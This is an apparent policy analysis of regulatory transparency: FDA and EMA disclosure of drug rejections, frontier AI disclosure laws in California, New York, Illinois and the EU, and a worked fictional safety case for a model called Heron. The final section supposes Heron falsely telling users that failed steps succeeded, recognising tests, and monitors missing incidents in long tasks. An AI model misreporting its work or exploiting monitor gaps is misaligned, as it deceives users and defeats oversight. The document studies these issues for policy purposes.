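Supporters of early disclosure need to show that publicity improves decisions more than private expert advice would. Comparing drugs that had an advisory committee meeting with drugs that didn't won't show this, because the FDA tends to call meetings on the difficult ones. Showing that people had the chance to comment isn't enough either. In the British reactor assessments, people commented while the design was under review, but there is no sign that they changed the outcome.

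The FDA could run an experiment on applications it considers uncertain enough to need outside advice. It would randomly assign half to an ordinary public meeting and half to a similar panel that met in private and whose papers were published after the decision. Before either meeting, the reviewers would record under seal what they intended to decide. Researchers could then count how often the final decision differed from the sealed one, and check years later which decisions had held up against new trials and safety reports.

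If 5% of decisions changed after private meetings and 15% after public ones, the experiment would need about 140 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FDA held 26 meetings with votes on first approvals in 2012. At that rate, the 140 public meetings would take five or six years, and at seven a year they would take 20.

The NRC's new rule, if it takes effect, would allow a quicker but weaker test. Researchers could compare licence renewals before and after February 2027 by counting the safety conditions the NRC attached or the problems inspectors later found. They would have to allow for the new 12-month deadline, which could reduce scrutiny for reasons unrelated to the committee.

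## Publishing refusals, withdrawals and rejection letters

The FDA publishes its reviews when it approves a drug, but until recently it published nothing when it rejected one. Advisory committee meetings were therefore one of the few ways for Americans to learn why the agency doubted a drug it went on to reject. European regulators publish their reasons in both cases.

### How Europe reports its failures

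Article 12 of Regulation 726/2004 requires every refusal to be made public, along with the reasons for it. If a company withdraws its application before EMA's committee gives an opinion, Article 11 requires the company to tell EMA why. EMA then publishes the explanation together with its own assessment report, if one exists, after deleting commercially confidential information. Without Article 11, a company that expected a refusal could withdraw without leaving a public record.

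How much EMA can publish about a withdrawn application depends on when the company withdraws it. The committee sends its first full list of questions on day 120 of the assessment, so an earlier withdrawal may leave little to report. If the company withdraws later, the report describes the trials and usually the objections that were still open. Readers can learn more about objections from this report than from one on an approved medicine, which tends to omit the assessors' questions. But the report can also be unfair to the company, because the assessors may not have examined the company's latest answers.

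Aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved against its advisers' vote, shows what readers gain when a regulator publishes its own reasons. EMA's committee recommended refusal in December 2021. Biogen asked for a re-examination, then withdrew its application in April 2022 before the re-examination was finished. Biogen said the committee didn't consider the data sufficient for a positive opinion. EMA said that the main trials conflicted and that nobody had established that removing amyloid helped patients. It added that brain scans had shown swelling or bleeding in some patients, which doctors might not be able to monitor properly in ordinary practice. Biogen's explanation alone wouldn't have told readers that the regulators doubted the drug's safety as well as its benefit.

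### Silence as the American default

When the FDA declines to approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter (CRL), which lists the deficiencies and often recommends how to fix them. The company can then resubmit, ask for a hearing or withdraw. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) cites an analysis by the consultancy Avalere Health, which found that 37% of drugs and biological products received a CRL in the 2018–2022 funding cycle.

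A federal rule, 21 CFR 314.430, keeps the FDA silent about unannounced applications. Jungman (2025) points out in *(Update) FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics* that a company could receive a rejection letter, fix the problems and resubmit without the public knowing until the drug was approved. If the company gave up instead, people might never hear that the drug had failed.

The rule makes an exception for abandoned drugs. Once nobody is working to get an application approved, its safety and effectiveness data generally become available on request. But the requester has to know the application existed, and a company can say it is still seeking approval.

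An FDA task force proposed in 2010 that the agency publish its rejection letters when it issued them. Companies objected, and the FDA didn't act on the proposal, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, spoke in favour of publication at his confirmation hearing but decided against it. He later wrote that the obstacle was always the staff time needed to redact the letters, not the industry's objections.

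### What companies announced instead

Without the letters, the public had to rely on the companies' press releases. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who could read both, published *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* in the BMJ. In 61 letters from 2008 to 2013, they identified 687 separate reasons for not approving a drug. The companies' press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%.

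For 11 of the letters, the company issued no press release. For another 13, the press release mentioned none of the FDA's reasons. Thirty-two letters called for a new clinical trial, and the company's press release mentioned this in 19 of those cases. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one company told the public about it.

The overall figure of 14% makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were because it counts a minor query the same as a fatal flaw. A company that announced the main reason for a rejection but left out ten minor ones would score badly. The figures on deaths and new trials don't have this problem, and they are the best evidence that companies left out things investors and patients would have wanted to know.

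People quote the study in different ways. FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) reports that companies left out 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns. This is consistent with Lurie's results, in which 52 of the 341 reasons about safety or efficacy (15%) reached the public. Eglovitch instead reports that 85% of companies didn't mention such concerns, which turns a share of the concerns into a share of the companies.

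### The FDA starts to publish

On 10 July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 rejection letters into one online database. All the letters concerned products that the agency later approved, and it had already published most of them in its approval packages.

The larger change came on 4 September, when the FDA released 89 letters about applications that were pending or withdrawn. It promised to publish future letters "promptly" after sending them to companies, and said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but not the company's name. Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff who now advises companies at the law firm Hogan Lovells, found that the release was the first public disclosure of the application in roughly two dozen cases.

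Lawyers immediately questioned whether the FDA could legally publish these letters. Rachel Turow of the law firm Skadden warned that the policy departed so far from 21 CFR 314.430 that someone might sue (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA to publish CRLs ‘promptly’ as drugs are rejected*). Jungman told a conference in June 2026 that publishing certain letters is "just not legal" (BioSpace, *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*).

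The objection is strongest when nobody has disclosed the application. If the company has announced it, the rule still restricts what the FDA may release from the file before approval, but lets the commissioner publish a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data that bears on a specific pending issue. The FDA would have to argue that a rejection letter counts as such a summary.

### The petition and the pause

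On 20 April 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The petition called the releases of rejection letters "unlawful" and asked the agency to stop them. According to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*, it also asked the FDA to warn a company before publishing its letter, allow it 10 days to object, and explain in writing if the agency published anyway.

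Covington examined 127 published letters about unapproved drugs. Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices* reports that in at least 61 cases the rejection hadn't been public (Lurie's sample is the same size by coincidence). In at least 36, or 28%, the application itself hadn't been public. Covington was arguing for a client, but this share is close to Jungman's two dozen out of 89.

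The FDA stopped posting new letters that month without announcing it. Its parent department confirmed only in July that the agency had "temporarily paused" the releases, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Marty Makary, the commissioner who introduced the policy, had left in May, so it isn't clear whether the petition, his departure or something else caused the pause.

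The FDA resumed publishing rejection letters on 10 July, days after confirming the pause. Fierce Biotech counted 14 new letters, as did the Citeline analysts cited in BioSpace's *FDA posts new rejection letters days after confirming pause*. BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) reports 16. All three describe the same Friday's release, so they probably counted differently, for example by treating two letters about one product as one. One letter, rejecting a liver cancer treatment, was only a day old, while the oldest was 11 weeks old.

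### An unsettled legal basis

To strengthen the FDA's legal position, Makary asked Congress in April for explicit authority to publish information from the letters. The wording quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's 2027 budget proposes permanent rare disease vouchers, easier entry to clinic* covers "deficiencies in safety and efficacy data", which wouldn't obviously include manufacturing problems.

The agency also planned a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the rule was only an entry on the government's agenda, with a proposal expected in October, and that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. Some news reports wrongly described the rule as already proposed. Even if the FDA adopts it, companies could still dispute what the agency leaves unredacted in a particular letter,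 because a rule can't override the statutes that protect trade secrets.

On 2 October, the FDA published a plan for greater transparency that put rejection letters first. Its answer to the petition was due by 17 October, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL’s Following Citizen’s Petition* (2026), though an agency can meet such a deadline by saying it needs more time. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency appeared to have halted the releases a second time.

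As of December 2026, readers cannot count on the FDA to publish new rejection letters promptly. The older letters are still useful. But Makary introduced the policy of prompt publication by announcement, and his successors can suspend it just as easily.

### Investors, patients and rivals

Investors have the most obvious interest in the letters. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, recalled a company that kept insisting it didn't know what the FDA wanted. When she obtained its letter and meeting minutes, she found that the agency had been clear and consistent. She says in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that companies now seem to give more detail about rejections. Disc Medicine, for example, published its letter when it announced its rejection.

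This is only an impression, and Baral knew of no formal study. Researchers could test it fairly easily by repeating Lurie's comparison. Most of the 89 letters released in September 2025 date from a time when companies didn't expect publication, so researchers could compare company announcements about those rejections with later ones.

Some critics doubt that helping investors is the FDA's job, according to BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures*. But disclosure matters to patients too. Someone deciding whether to join another trial of a rejected drug would want to know if more people had died on it in the last one. Patients also gain if other companies learn from the letters and avoid repeating a mistake.

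The companies' most serious complaint is that the FDA exposes products they have abandoned or are still trying to fix. The petition argues that a published rejection can cause "unjustified concerns" about a drug that the agency later approves. This can happen, especially when the problem was in a factory rather than the drug. But withholding rejection letters also misleads people, and the FDA can reduce the harm from publishing them by adding its reasons for the later approval beside the old letter.

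Covington also claims that the letter to Immedica Pharma gave competitors a "roadmap" to approval, the word PTC used about its Translarna report. The claim combines two kinds of information. If the FDA told Immedica how it expects companies to show that a certain type of drug works, every company developing that type of drug should know, and the first to fail shouldn't be able to keep the standard to itself. But the FDA should delete details of Immedica's own methods if they are valuable and not already public.

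Companies still apply to EMA even though it has published refusals and withdrawals for years, which makes it less likely that publicity would drive applicants away. But EMA also gives companies 15 days to propose deletions from an assessment report, and the FDA has offered nothing similar for rejection letters. Capricor, whose cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy the FDA rejected, complained that it had received no warning and that the agency had misinterpreted its data.

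Covington's request for 10 days' notice is therefore reasonable and needn't end prompt publication, but it would take staff time. Jungman said that when she worked at the agency, officials considered negotiating redactions with companies but didn't have the people to do it. They also worried that an employee who failed to redact a secret might face criminal charges. In her view, Makary solved the staffing problem by not letting companies take part.

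### What the redacted letters add

In the September batch, the FDA left most of the clinical and statistical deficiencies readable but blacked out most of those about product quality, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025). This division is sensible in principle because most trade secrets concern manufacturing, but readers may learn almost nothing from a letter about a manufacturing problem.

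BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* compares several of these letters with what was already public.

| Product and company | Already public | What the letter added |
|---|---|---|
| Elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a rare genetic disease (Stealth) | The rejection, without the FDA's specific concerns | A study had missed its main goals, and some later results depended on patients' effort, so they could be biased if patients knew they were taking the drug |
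| MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder (Lykos) | Much of the dispute, from a public advisory meeting | Lykos hadn't submitted data on effects that participants or therapists considered "positive or favorable", which the FDA needed to judge the risk of abuse |
| RP1 for melanoma (Replimune) | Most of the FDA's objections | Little |
| Odronextamab, a cancer drug (Regeneron) | Problems at a contractor's factory | Little |
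| Kresladi, a gene therapy (Rocket) | The FDA wanted more manufacturing information | Nothing new, because most of the letter was redacted |

The letters on elamipretide and MDMA justify much of the effort. Families affected by Barth syndrome could learn from the elamipretide letter why the FDA wasn't convinced that the drug worked, which Stealth hadn't explained in detail when it announced the rejection. The other three letters added little, but two of the companies that received them had already been fairly open about the reasons. A letter that only confirms a company's account still has some value, because readers no longer have to take the company's word for it.

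Even an unredacted letter would be a poor substitute for a European report. The FDA writes the letter to a company that already knows the trials, so it lists the problems without setting out all the evidence. The staff reviews behind the letter generally stay confidential, although the FDA would have to publish them if it approved the drug. The minutes of its meetings with the company generally stay confidential too. Readers therefore often can't judge whether the FDA was right to doubt a trial.

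Lurie, who later became president of CSPI, wants the FDA to go further. In RAPS's *Advocacy group calls for greater transparency at FDA*, he and a co-author urge it to publish rejections for every type of product and acknowledge every application it receives. He has campaigned for openness for years, but the second proposal would fix a gap, because without a list of applications nobody outside the FDA can tell which rejection letters are missing from the database.

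## What frontier AI laws require developers to publish and let them redact

No law required the FDA to post rejection letters, so it could stop. Statutes in California, New York and Illinois do require frontier AI developers to publish documents about catastrophic risk, and developers who sign the EU's code of practice make similar commitments. In each case, the developer writes the documents about its own models and decides what to redact. The EU's AI regulator receives the unredacted version, and Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor to read it. California and New York don't require developers to show it to anyone outside the company.

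### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

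A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information.

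The developer may redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. This is stricter than Anthropic's voluntary policy, under which the company only aims to justify its redactions. But no officer of the developer has to swear to the reasons, whereas an officer must do so when a reactor company withholds information from the NRC.

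The redaction rule has a large gap because the transparency report need only summarise the risk assessments. A company that leaves an awkward result out of the summary hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to mark the omission, explain it or keep the missing material for five years. The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a serious enough omission might still be illegal, though the company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

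California receives other information in confidence. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. The office doesn't automatically receive unredacted frameworks or transparency reports, or the full assessments behind the summaries.

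### New York's amended law

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law and copies its redaction rule almost word for word.

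The amendment removed the state's access to developers' unredacted safety protocols. The original act required developers to make these available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The redaction and confidential reporting sections of the amended act don't include this right of access. The state will still receive summaries of internal risk assessments through a new office in its financial services department.

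New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. This small difference could matter because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to write vaguely. Vague text also needs no redaction, so readers won't see that anything is missing. New York's wording gives officials some basis for objecting to vague descriptions.

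### The audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The act has the same redaction rule, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result.

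The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

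Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask for access to the report, the act entitles them only to the redacted version. But a separate clause exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public records requests. Lawmakers evidently expected that officials might obtain one, but the audit clause gives them no right to it.

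Illinois also lets a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The conditions for designation require the federal rules to cover incident reporting and independent audits, but don't mention public frameworks or redactions. A developer could therefore argue that following designated federal rules excuses it from Illinois's publication requirements. California's similar clause covers only the duty to report incidents.

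### The EU's full report and public summary

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, separates what the regulator reads from what the public reads. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

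A signatory writes a safety framework and a Model Report for each model the chapter covers. The Model Report explains how the developer assessed the risks, what safeguards it uses and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, so it is the closest of these documents to a safety case. The developer gives both documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

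The public gets summarised versions only if and insofar as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate serious risks. The developer may remove anything that would make its safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require it to mark or explain these removals. Like EMA, the AI Office has a confidential file to read. EMA must publish an assessment, but the code doesn't require the AI Office to do so.

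The table compares the four sets of rules as they stand in December 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the public text | Developer | Developer | Developer, plus an auditor for the audit report | Developer |
| Published documents | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Framework, transparency report, and audit report with a summary | Summaries of the framework and Model Report |
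| Redaction grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Same as California | Same as California | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
| Marking of deletions | Describe their character and justification | Same as California | Same as California | Not required |
| Outsiders entitled to the full text | None routinely | None routinely | Auditor, from 2028 | AI Office |
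| Who can challenge a deletion | Attorney general | Attorney general | Auditor, in its report, and attorney general | AI Office, or anyone who requests the document from the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

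Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is the source for New York's penalties, and it adds that the original act allowed fines of up to $30 million. The American fines are small for these companies, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". The EU fines are for breaches of the AI Act, not of the code, and the Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026.

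### Whether anyone has to check a deletion

Critics of the California model say that nobody outside the company has the job of checking what it publishes. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm Akerman similarly finds no clear mechanism in California or New York for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. Outsiders can sometimes catch a company breaking a public commitment, but redactions are even harder to check because outsiders can't read the deleted text.

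The critics are right about California, although the law allows redactions to be challenged. A redaction must be "necessary", so the attorney general could argue in court that an excessive one made the document non-compliant. The company must keep the deleted text. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect a problem. The civil penalty also applies only to large developers.

That suspicion is most likely to come from an employee who has read both versions. California's AI law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general with reasonable cause. Employees without that responsibility have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The AI law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist instead.

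The criticism is stronger in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions and, like California's law, requires no audit. However, the state's regulator may consider additional publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A rule giving officials the full text would restore much of what the amendment removed.

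From 2028, the Illinois law largely addresses the critics' concerns. The audit covers compliance with all of Section 10, including the redaction rule, so the auditor should check whether each type of deletion was necessary and whether the developer described it properly. METR's reviews of Anthropic were broader because METR also assessed whether a deletion affected the conclusions. An auditor under the Illinois law could therefore approve a lawful redaction without telling the public that it affects the conclusions.

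The audit may also come long after a model's release. If a developer releases a model in February and receives its audit in December, people will have used the model for ten months before learning that the developer redacted too much. The developer then redacts the audit report too, and although the next year's auditor can check those redactions, the developer also chooses that auditor.

In Europe, the AI Office can compare the full Model Report with the public summary, though the code doesn't direct it to. Outsiders can request a Model Report held by the Commission under the same EU access law that EMA applied to PTC's trial report, and the Commission would have to justify a refusal. The request might well fail, because the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and EU courts have let it presume that some kinds of file are confidential. But none of the three state laws gives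 the public a comparable way to challenge a deletion. The Illinois act expressly rules out private lawsuits over violations, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini says New York's does too. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty.

### Trade secrets and contracts

Developers have voiced concerns about trade secrets most clearly over another California law, AB 2013, which requires them to publish a summary of their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* reports the concern that detailed disclosures would help competitors reconstruct a training strategy. That is plausible, because a model can owe much of its advantage to how its developer chose and cleaned the data. The concern is weaker for SB 53, which doesn't require developers to disclose training data and expressly allows trade-secret redactions.

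The state laws don't let developers redact text just because it is commercially sensitive. To cut a commercially sensitive passage that contained no intellectual property, like the one METR noticed in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, a developer would have to show that it was a trade secret or find another ground. The EU code's term, "sensitive commercial information", is broader and would probably cover such a passage.

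Anthropic's policy allows redactions to meet contractual obligations, but the state redaction rules don't. If a supplier gives a developer test methods under a confidentiality agreement, the statutes' trade secret protection doesn't cover them, because it applies only to the developer's own secrets. The developer might still redact the methods on the ground of complying with the law, since disclosing another company's secrets can be unlawful. But that ground wouldn't cover information that is merely embarrassing, even if a contract required the developer to keep it confidential. A contract overrides California's law only if it is with a federal body and strictly conflicts with that law.

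ZwillGen, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns developers that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures. Some large developers seem to find the rules acceptable. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and released a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic says in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it was the first AI lab to support the bill. Both companies were already publishing frameworks, so the new duties require less change from them than from a more secretive rival.

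### The first year in practice

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy. In its account, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The report also says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. It discloses that several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

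The report's word "verify" overstates what the statute provides, since officials get summaries and incident reports but no routine access to the full documents. Singer and colleagues are more persuasive when they list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The state also took time to set up its confidential channel. In February 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had contact details on its website but no official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

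*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already found in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall can't be due to secrecy that every developer needs. The study scored only published commitments, so a company with good but unpublished procedures would have done badly. It came out just before SB 53 took effect and can serve as a baseline for measuring whether the law has led companies to publish more.

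Neither source measures how often developers redact the documents the laws require, or whether their reasons are good. California's first annual reports, due on 1 January 2027, may not help, because they have to cover only safety incidents and employees' complaints. The Illinois audits, first due in 2028, should provide the first regular outside evidence about redactions.

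## Publishing an AI deployment argument in part: a worked example

Nobody has yet counted how often frontier AI developers redact the documents these laws require, or checked how much the deletions matter. The company below, its model Heron and all of Heron's figures are fictional, but the example can at least show where the difficulties lie.

The company wants to let anyone with an online account use Heron. It will not share the model's weights, which are the numbers a thief would need to run it elsewhere. The company argues that the 1 March version is safe enough to release because five claims hold. The argument covers that version for at most a year.

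| Claim | Evidence in the full file | The company's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Heron gives untrained people little help towards a biological weapon | 120 volunteers planned a harmless task that stands in for the real one. The 60 with Heron averaged 41 points out of 100, and the 60 with only a search engine averaged 36 (difference 5, 95% confidence interval −1 to 11) | An average gain of 15 points |
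| 2. The safeguards hold | Filters blocked 4,975 of 5,000 dangerous requests (99.5%). Hired attackers took 900 hours to find a way round them. The company repaired the fault and attacked the repair for 100 hours | 99% blocked |
| 3. Criminal groups can't steal the weights | A hired team tried for six weeks and failed. It found three serious weaknesses, and the company has repaired two | No theft during the test |
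| 4. Heron shows no serious misaligned conduct, such as deceiving users or disabling controls | In 8,000 runs of 400 test scenarios, staff saw no serious incident and six they classed as minor | 5 serious incidents in 10,000 runs |
| 5. Monitoring works | Monitors caught 184 of 200 incidents that staff had staged (92%): 166 of 170 in short tasks, but only 18 of 30 in tasks lasting over eight hours | 90% caught |

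The claims depend on one another, so a deletion under one can weaken several. A thief who copied the weights could remove the filters and run Heron without monitoring, so claims 2 and 5 fail if claim 3 does. Claim 5 also backs up claim 4, because the monitors are meant to catch misconduct that testing missed.

### Four ways to publish the argument

A short summary on the model of those for medical devices could consist of five true sentences:

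> Heron gives untrained people limited help with biological weapons. Its filters block over 99% of dangerous requests. Specialists tested the security of its weights. Heron showed no serious misconduct in testing. Monitors catch over 90% of staged incidents.

A reader can argue about whether these standards are high enough, since a filter that stops 99% of a million dangerous requests lets 10,000 through. She can challenge little else, because she has no way of knowing that the company left out the short retest, the unrepaired weakness, the six minor incidents and the trouble with long tasks.

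An outside assessor who had read the whole file might write:

> We accept claims 1, 3 and 4. On claim 2, we consider 100 hours too short a test of the repair. On claim 5, the monitors miss too much in long tasks, so we advise the company not to offer long tasks yet.

This is shorter than the company's summary and much more informative. The reader can dispute the assessor's reasoning on claims 2 and 5 but sees only a verdict on the other three. The report doesn't mention the six incidents because the assessor agreed that they were minor.

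The company could instead publish its full argument with any omissions marked, or release the evidence itself: the volunteers' scores, the 8,000 transcripts, the attackers' notes and the security team's report. The table shows what a reader could dispute in each format.

| Claim | Template summary | Assessor's report | Full argument with gaps | Release of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological weapons | Only the word "limited" | Only the verdict | The size of the gain and the limit | The scoring, and which volunteers gained most |
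| 2. Safeguards | Whether 99% is enough | Whether 100 hours was enough | The same, if the company prints the hours | Everything, but attackers could use it |
| 3. Weights | Nothing | Only the verdict | Whether to wait for the last repair | Everything, but thieves could use it |
| 4. Misconduct | Nothing | Only the verdict | Whether the six incidents were minor | The label on each incident |
| 5. Monitoring | Whether 90% is enough | Whether to allow long tasks | Whether the average hides a weak spot | Each missed incident |

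Releasing the evidence works best for claim 1, where the company could publish the volunteers' scores without naming them or describing the task. The evidence for claims 2 and 3 is close to a set of instructions for an attack, so few people would want it published.

### The developer's text with its gaps

The company chooses the third format and proposes eight deletions:

> **Claim 1.** Volunteers planned a stand-in task, [gap A]. Those using Heron averaged 41 points and those using a search engine averaged 36 (difference 5, interval −1 to 11, limit 15). Heron helped most with [gap B]. **Claim 2.** The filters blocked 4,975 of 5,000 dangerous requests (limit 99%). After 900 hours, hired attackers found a way round them, [gap C]. We repaired the fault and attacked the repair for [gap D]. **Claim 3.** A hired team spent six weeks trying to steal the weights, as a criminal group might, and failed.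 It found three serious weaknesses, [gap E]. **Claim 4.** In 8,000 runs of 400 scenarios, [gap F], we saw no serious misconduct (limit 5 in 10,000). We classed six incidents as minor, [gap G]. In 22% of runs, Heron wrote that it might be in a test. **Claim 5.** The monitors caught 184 of 200 staged incidents (limit 90%). They did worst in [gap H].

For each gap, the company should publish the information below. A substitute statement tells the reader something about the deleted passage without reproducing it.

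| Gap | Ground claimed | Size | Claims affected | Substitute statement | Outsiders who have read the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hazardous detail | 60 words | 1 | The task leaves out laboratory work, where specialists expect Heron to help less | Three biosecurity specialists |
| B | Hazardous detail | 45 words | 1 | The largest gain on any of the eight steps was 10 to 15 points | The same three |
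| C | Description weakens a safeguard | 140 words | 2 | The method worked on most dangerous topics | The attackers and the assessor |
| D | Description weakens a safeguard | 2 words | 2 | None needed: restore "100 hours" | The assessor |
| E | Description weakens a safeguard | 2 pages | 2, 3 and 5 | We have repaired two and will repair the third by 30 April | The security team and the assessor |
| F | Publication spoils test items | 900 pages | 4 | The scenarios cover five kinds of misconduct, with 80 of each | The assessor |
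| G | Publication spoils test items | 110 words | 4 | In all six, Heron told a user that a failed step had succeeded | The assessor |
| H | Description weakens a safeguard | 1 table | 4 and 5 | In one common kind of task, detection missed the 90% limit | The assessor |

The substitute for gap A gives a direction, the one for gap B gives a range, and the one for gap H gives a missed threshold. Each reveals less than the original but gives the reader something to check the claim against.

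### Whether a reader can tell if she agrees

Under Anthropic's policy, a report is "significantly redacted" if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. This test gives a different result for each claim in Heron's text.

On claim 1, the reader can see that even the top of the confidence interval, 11 points, is within the company's limit. But most amateurs may fail at a single step, and an average over eight steps could hide a large gain on that one. She knows from the substitute for gap B that Heron's largest gain was 10 to 15 points, but not whether it came on the step that matters. She can't decide until one of the specialists tells her whether it did, which the specialist could do without naming the step.

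Gap D, under claim 2, is the smallest deletion and one of the worst. The company justifies it by arguing that attackers would learn how little testing the repair had received. Attackers could do almost nothing with that information, but the reader needs it. If attackers find faults at a steady rate of one every 900 hours, a 100-hour test would miss the next one about nine times in ten. With the two deleted words restored, the reader has good reason to reject the claim as it stands, or at least to want a longer test.

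Claim 3 fails the test even with the substitute. The reader knows that a weakness remains and when the company expects to fix it. But she has to rely on the assessor to judge whether a thief could use it in the meantime, because only someone who has read the two pages can tell.

Claim 4 passes because of the substitute for gap G. With no serious incidents in 8,000 runs, she can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3.7 in 10,000. But if she counts telling a user that a failed step succeeded as a serious incident, the observed rate becomes 7.5 in 10,000, which is above the company's limit. The same problem arose in Study 329, where the dispute was over how the company had labelled side effects.

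She might also exclude the runs in which Heron suspected a test, which would raise the upper bound to 4.8 in 10,000, just under the limit. The bound would be higher if runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has recommended tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. A company that follows this advice will know how often its model recognises tests, and can publish that rate without revealing anything about the scenarios.

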